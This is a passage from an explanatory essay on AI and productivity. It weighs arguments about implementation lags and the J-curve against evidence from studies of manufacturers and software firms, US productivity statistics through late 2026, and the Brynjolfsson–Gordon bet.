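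Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has a more general doubt, because he thinks productivity growth has been in long-run decline and that the computer boom of 1995–2004 was a one-off interruption. Even during the boom, Gordon (2000) pointed out that some internet use at work, such as trading shares during the day, was consumption. The slowdown after 2004 fits his view, but it would also fit a lull between two waves of growth. A one-off gain from computers is weak evidence about AI unless the two technologies do much the same thing.

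Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that AI compares poorly with earlier digital tools. Tools such as spreadsheets made it faster to calculate and to find information, and people could generally rely on the results. AI produces the text or code itself and can be wrong in plausible ways, so someone with expertise has to check it. The net gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it, and Frey calls that checking time a verification tax.

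Frey's main evidence is a contrast between two studies. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14%, in standardised work where errors were fairly easy to spot. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and correcting. That trial used tools from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so 19% is a poor guide to programming now. Better models also do not determine who is responsible for a mistake in a court filing or a medical decision. Frey's remedies are audit trails, records of where claims come from and clear standards for checking. Institutions need time to build these, so his argument partly supports a long delay as well as a small gain.

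### Why the delay could be shorter

Factories had to wait for utilities to build generating stations and lines before they could use central electric power, but AI reaches most users over networks and on devices they already have. In the customer-service study, the productivity gain grew from 14% in the first month to about 25% after three months, and the employer did not have to rebuild anything.

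AI can also do some of the reorganising, which electric motors could not. For example, it can write the software that connects two departments' records or draft the training material for a new process. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that firms installing large business-planning systems almost always spend several times as much on redesigning processes and training staff as on the hardware and software. Much of that redesign and training is office work of the kind AI does. Factory managers also lacked a shortcut that Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in 2017: once one machine has learned a skill, others can copy it over a network, as Waymo's self-driving cars do.

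A quicker transition would also change the J-curve. If AI makes reorganisation cheaper, firms have less unmeasured investment to make, so the statistics understate productivity by less. If firms instead make the same investment in fewer years, the understatement is larger but ends sooner.

The economists Jones and Tonetti describe a delay that does not come from reorganisation. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, historically by at least 3 percentage points a year. If the machine and the worker cost the same today and the machine's relative cost falls by 3% a year, the machine is about 26% cheaper after ten years. With AI improving much faster than that, the wait would be shorter. There would be hardly any wait for tasks where a new model is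 far cheaper than a person when it is released.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, worked out what different speeds would mean for the American economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. Their model is close to Acemoglu's formula, with capital and unemployment added:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
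|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP gain over six years | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* likens the economic impact of its modest scenario to that of the internet. In that scenario, TFP rises as much as in Acemoglu's forecast, but in six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030, which would rule out a delay like electricity's.

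Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The model assumes the speed of adoption, so it shows what fast adoption would do, but not that it will happen. It also doesn't include a separate stock of redesigned processes and know-how that firms must build first. Its results cast doubt on a popular argument for expecting fast gains, that AI will accelerate research and so raise productivity everywhere. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical work. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, since the model omits some ways AI research could speed up automation.

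The best reply to the case for speed is that getting access to AI is easier than putting it to use. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact, however capable it is, if nobody uses it. Established firms are good at their current way of working and often have reasons to protect it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which firms more than five years old, as a group, contributed little to productivity growth because declines at some offset improvements at others. If progress comes largely from new firms replacing old ones, AI may shorten each project without speeding up that turnover much. But AI may also make it cheaper to start a firm, and electrification offers no guide to how much that would matter.

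### What would count against the idea

Korinek and colleagues observe that AI has had fairly muted effects on the labour market so far, even though its use has grown rapidly. Both the modest scenario and the first years of the extreme one would look like this. Weak productivity growth is just as ambiguous. Someone who believes in an implementation lag can take a boom as confirmation and the absence of one as a reason to wait longer.

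Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that the optimists would have to change their minds if productivity growth never recovered, but they did not say how long to wait. The electricity analogy doesn't settle this, because it is unclear which year to count from for AI. Aghion and Bunel took a lag of thirty years from electricity, counted from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, and concluded in 2024 that the gains would probably arrive within a few years. If they had counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the same lag would have put the gains in the early 2050s.

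The J-curve is easier to test than the dynamo analogy because it predicts only errors in the productivity statistics. It does not predict whether or when AI will raise true TFP, or whether adopting firms will do worse at first. It can explain weak growth only if firms' spending on retraining and reorganisation is rising quickly. If that spending rises for years and then levels off, and measured TFP still does not improve, the most likely explanation is that the money created little useful capital.

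The model also limits how much disappointing growth unmeasured investment can explain. This investment has to keep rising to hold measured growth down, so hiding one percentage point of growth a year for ten years would require it to reach a tenth of the economy or more. That much staff time and consultancy would be hard to overlook in surveys of firms.

Forecasts with dates are even easier to check. Aghion and Bunel, comparing AI with earlier technologies, expect it to raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points over the decade from 2024, which should be visible well before the decade ends. Penn Wharton's forecast peak of 0.2 points would be very hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the data. Almost all the divergence between the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues comes after 2027, so figures up to late 2026 are little help in telling them apart.

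## What firm and national data show about AI so far

### An early loss at American manufacturers

The most detailed evidence for a firm-level dip comes from American factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) used surveys they had helped the US Census Bureau design. The main survey covers about 28,500 plants in 2021. A second dataset covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in both 2012 and 2017, and tax records show how those firms grew up to 2021. The data predate ChatGPT. The AI they cover included machine vision, sales forecasting and predictive maintenance, and only about 23% of plants used any of it in 2021.

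They scored each business by how much AI it used and estimated the effect of a score one standard deviation higher:

| Comparison | Period | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with otherwise similar plants | 2021 | −1.3% (TFP) |
| Firms with their own past | 2012–2017 | about −2% (TFP) |
| Plants that adopted only because they had the expertise | 2021 | −44% (TFP) |
| Later growth of firms using AI by 2017 | 2017–2021 | +0.3% (labour productivity, over four years) |

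The main difficulty is selection, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. In the raw data, plants that used more AI also produced more. That advantage disappeared once McElheran and colleagues allowed for size and industry. It became a loss of 1.3% when they also allowed for management practices, other digital tools and the amount of capital. That loss could still partly reflect struggling plants turning to AI in the hope of improving, as plants with lower labour productivity in 2019 were slightly more likely to be using AI in 2021. The 2% estimate largely avoids this problem, since it compares each firm with itself and assumes only that hardly any firm used AI in 2012.

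The 44% estimate needs much more caution. It relies on whether plant managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Plants whose managers did not name it used more AI, and McElheran and colleagues assume that the answer was related to productivity only through AI use. The estimate applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose adoption of AI depended on having the expertise, and these were much less digitised than average. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 13% to 65%.

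The assumption is also open to doubt. About 88% of managers did not name expertise as a barrier, and many of them may never have considered it because they thought AI was too expensive or saw no use for it. Managers who did name it may have looked into AI more seriously and may run better plants. McElheran and colleagues checked this at workshops making small custom batches and at single-plant firms, where expertise made no clear difference to AI use. It made no clear difference to productivity there either, as they had hoped, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a direct effect large enough to produce the whole result. A loss of 1 to 2% is a safer estimate for the ordinary adopter.

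The results varied greatly with firm age. The coefficients imply that firms younger than about 13 years had no loss on average between 2012 and 2017. After 2017, greater AI use was associated with about 1.1% more labour productivity growth over four years at a five-year-old firm, 0.3% at a 25-year-old firm and none at a firm in its mid-forties. Firms that were trying to enter new markets also had smaller initial losses.

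The firms that did best after 2017 were mostly the kind that had lost little or nothing before. Overall, the data show a clear fall in productivity but only the beginning of a recovery. The average firm was about 25 years old, and its gain by 2021 was roughly a sixth of its earlier loss, although the two figures measure productivity differently. That gain is probably overstated because it excludes firms that closed before 2021.

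McElheran and colleagues use "J-curve" to mean a real loss at the firm, whereas the J-curve in the 2021 model is a measurement error. They found some direct evidence of disruption. AI use increased the stock of half-finished goods, a sign that the stages of production had become less coordinated. Older plants also stopped using some helpful management practices, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures.

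McElheran and colleagues estimate that the lost habits explain roughly half of the TFP loss at older plants. They get this share by dividing one percentage loss by another, but percentage losses this large are not additive. Using logarithms, which are additive, gives a share of about a third, the figure they reported in an April 2025 draft. Some of the remaining loss could still be unrecorded investment in redesigning the plants' processes.

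### More code, but not much more software

Newer evidence on generative AI comes from software companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, whose product tracks the work of engineering teams, and cover each stage from writing code to finishing a project. Because firms adopted AI tools at different dates, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at each firm that adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet done so.

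AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of submissions for review by 23%. The older coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, had smaller effects of 5 to 12%, mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But firms did not complete significantly more tasks or projects with either kind of tool. For agents, Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the tasks had become bigger, which would hide a gain.

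The extra code was held up in review. At most software companies, a colleague has to read a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. Employment did not change significantly.

This resembles the factories that switched to group drive and kept their old layout. A software firm with AI agents can write code much faster, but its review process was designed for the amount that people used to write. In both cases, most of the gain at one stage is lost because the stages around it have not changed. The study therefore supports an implementation lag. It does not support a firm-level dip, since the estimated effects on output were small but positive.

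The comparison works less well if the code itself is the problem. More comments and revisions could mean that agents wrote worse code than people did. In that case, better models would clear the review queue without any reorganisation, and agents have improved since March 2026. If reviewers are overwhelmed instead, firms could let AI do some of the reviewing, or stop reviewing low-risk changes. Either fix should take much less time than building a new factory. Firms might also decide that careful human review is worth the delay, in which case the checking burden that worries Frey would be permanent and part of the potential gain would never arrive.

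With an upper limit of 12%, the study also cannot rule out an important gain. Few managers would be disappointed if output rose by 8% with the same staff, but this study could not reliably tell such a rise from zero. Counting completed tasks also does not measure whether the tasks became more valuable.

### American productivity up to late 2026

American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to official figures that appeared on 5 November in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A single quarter means little, since the quarterly rates for 2025 alone ranged from −0.9% to 5.2%. Longer periods, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and, for the latest year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, are more informative:

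| Period | Labour productivity growth, per year |
|---|---|
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Since 1947 | 2.1% |

Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but only at its long-run average rate. Growth was higher in 2024 than it has been since, although firms' use of AI has kept rising.

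The size of the pickup depends on the starting date and on data revisions. From the end of 2019 to mid-2026, productivity growth averaged 2.1% a year. Syverson starts in mid-2022, after the distortions of the pandemic had unwound, and gets about 2.2%. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) starts at the beginning of 2023 and gets 2.5%, compared with 3.3% in the boom of 1996 to 2004. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised measured productivity growth by lowering its estimates of hours worked between the spring of 2024 and the autumn of 2025 while leaving its output estimates unchanged.

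Productivity also rises when firms get busier. A restaurant that fills more tables with the same cooks and ovens has higher TFP, but its technology is no better. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) is a quarterly series that tries to remove this effect by estimating how hard people work and how many hours a week machines run. In the four quarters to mid-2026, TFP grew 1.1%, but adjusted TFP fell 0.4%.

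In the same series, labour productivity (output per hour) in the business sector grew about 2.0% over those four quarters. Roughly 0.9 percentage points came from more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce, and 1.5 points came from more intensive use of labour and capital. Everything else, including changes in technology, subtracted about 0.4 points.

Those figures date from 10 August. The official estimate of second-quarter labour productivity growth has since risen from 1.4% to 2.1%, the figure in 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). If nothing else changed, that would add less than 0.2 points to the four-quarter total and leave adjusted TFP growth slightly below zero. Nobody observes effort directly, so one year of this series is weak evidence about technology, but it shows no clear sign of an AI boom. Fortune (2026) quotes San Francisco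 Fed researchers who think a long period of high growth is usually obvious only in hindsight.

### Are the gains already visible?

In a *Financial Times* article in early 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote that the American data for 2025 suggested a move from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", in which earlier efforts begin to appear as measured output. Andrew McAfee quotes the article and agrees with it in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026). McAfee, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve model with Brynjolfsson, co-founded Workhelix, a company that advises businesses on AI, so all three have a commercial interest in whether AI raises productivity.

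Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, read the data differently. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth has been small so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread. They report that businesses are adopting AI quickly, but that most use it lightly or not at all. They still consider it likely that AI will eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

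The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Carollo and colleagues focus mainly on generative AI. Rock told McAfee that the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to appear in them. That would fit an acceleration that began around 2022, but it fits less well with the data from manufacturing, the one sector where researchers have measured the older technology's effects at scale. Manufacturers that used AI by 2017 had gained very little productivity from it by 2021, and manufacturing productivity as a whole has grown only 0.5% a year since the end of 2019. Machine learning may have done more for productivity in finance or online retail, but researchers would still have to show that.

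Syverson compared sectors to test whether AI caused the acceleration in productivity. If it did, the sectors that use AI most should have increased their contribution to national productivity growth the most. They did on average, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, with low AI use and a large acceleration. Excluding it more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky. He also offers a competing explanation for the timing. Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic ended, just when productivity began to pick up and while AI investment was still small.

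The J-curve model makes it hard to accept that generative AI has already reached the harvest phase. In the model, that phase comes late in the process of retraining and redesign, and if most firms hardly use AI yet, most of that work should still be ahead of them. If the economy were in the harvest phase, official figures would be overstating true TFP growth.

### Data centres and the investment nobody counts

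Spending on AI now shows up clearly in the national accounts. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in investment in data centres and their chips, large enough to raise memory chip prices and add to inflation. Statisticians count this spending as investment, so it does not cause the J-curve error. But they largely miss the retraining and redesign at firms that use AI.

Multiplying data-centre spending by the ratios that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used in 2017 would be a poor way to estimate this missing investment, because those ratios describe firms that bought computers and reorganised around them. A handful of companies now build most of the data centres and sell access to them, and their customers do the reorganising. A data centre that serves a million casual users may lead to very little reorganising.

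Suppose true TFP growth in the year to mid-2026 was 1%, and the adjusted figure was −0.4% only because statisticians missed some investment. If we ignore the smaller, opposite effect of unmeasured capital already in use, the missed investment would have to have risen during the year by an amount equal to about 1.4% of business output. Workers' pay makes up about 53% of output, so if the investment consisted entirely of staff time, it would take another 2.6% of all working hours, or about an hour a week for every worker.

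That is conceivable for one year, but to keep the same amount of growth out of the official figures each year, firms would have to add another hour a week every year. That would be surprising when most of them barely used AI. Unmeasured investment may well be lowering the official figures somewhat, but probably not by enough to hide a boom.

### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a public bet on productivity growth, registered on the website Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if American labour productivity outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Otherwise Gordon wins. The stakes are $400, although Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (2025) that he thought of it as more of a reputational bet. The threshold looked demanding when they made the bet. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged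 only 1.1% in the 2010s, on the figures available then.

Brynjolfsson is now well ahead. Growth averaged 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026 and was stronger still in the third quarter. Counting from the end of 2019, he needs only about 1% a year from here on, so he would win even if growth fell back to the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019. By August 2026, the 14 forecasters who had answered the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66% chance. That seems low, unless they expected a serious slump or large downward revisions.

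Gordon would then have been wrong about the pace of growth in the 2020s, but the outcome of the bet does not depend on what caused that growth. ChatGPT appeared almost three years into the decade, after the acceleration had begun.
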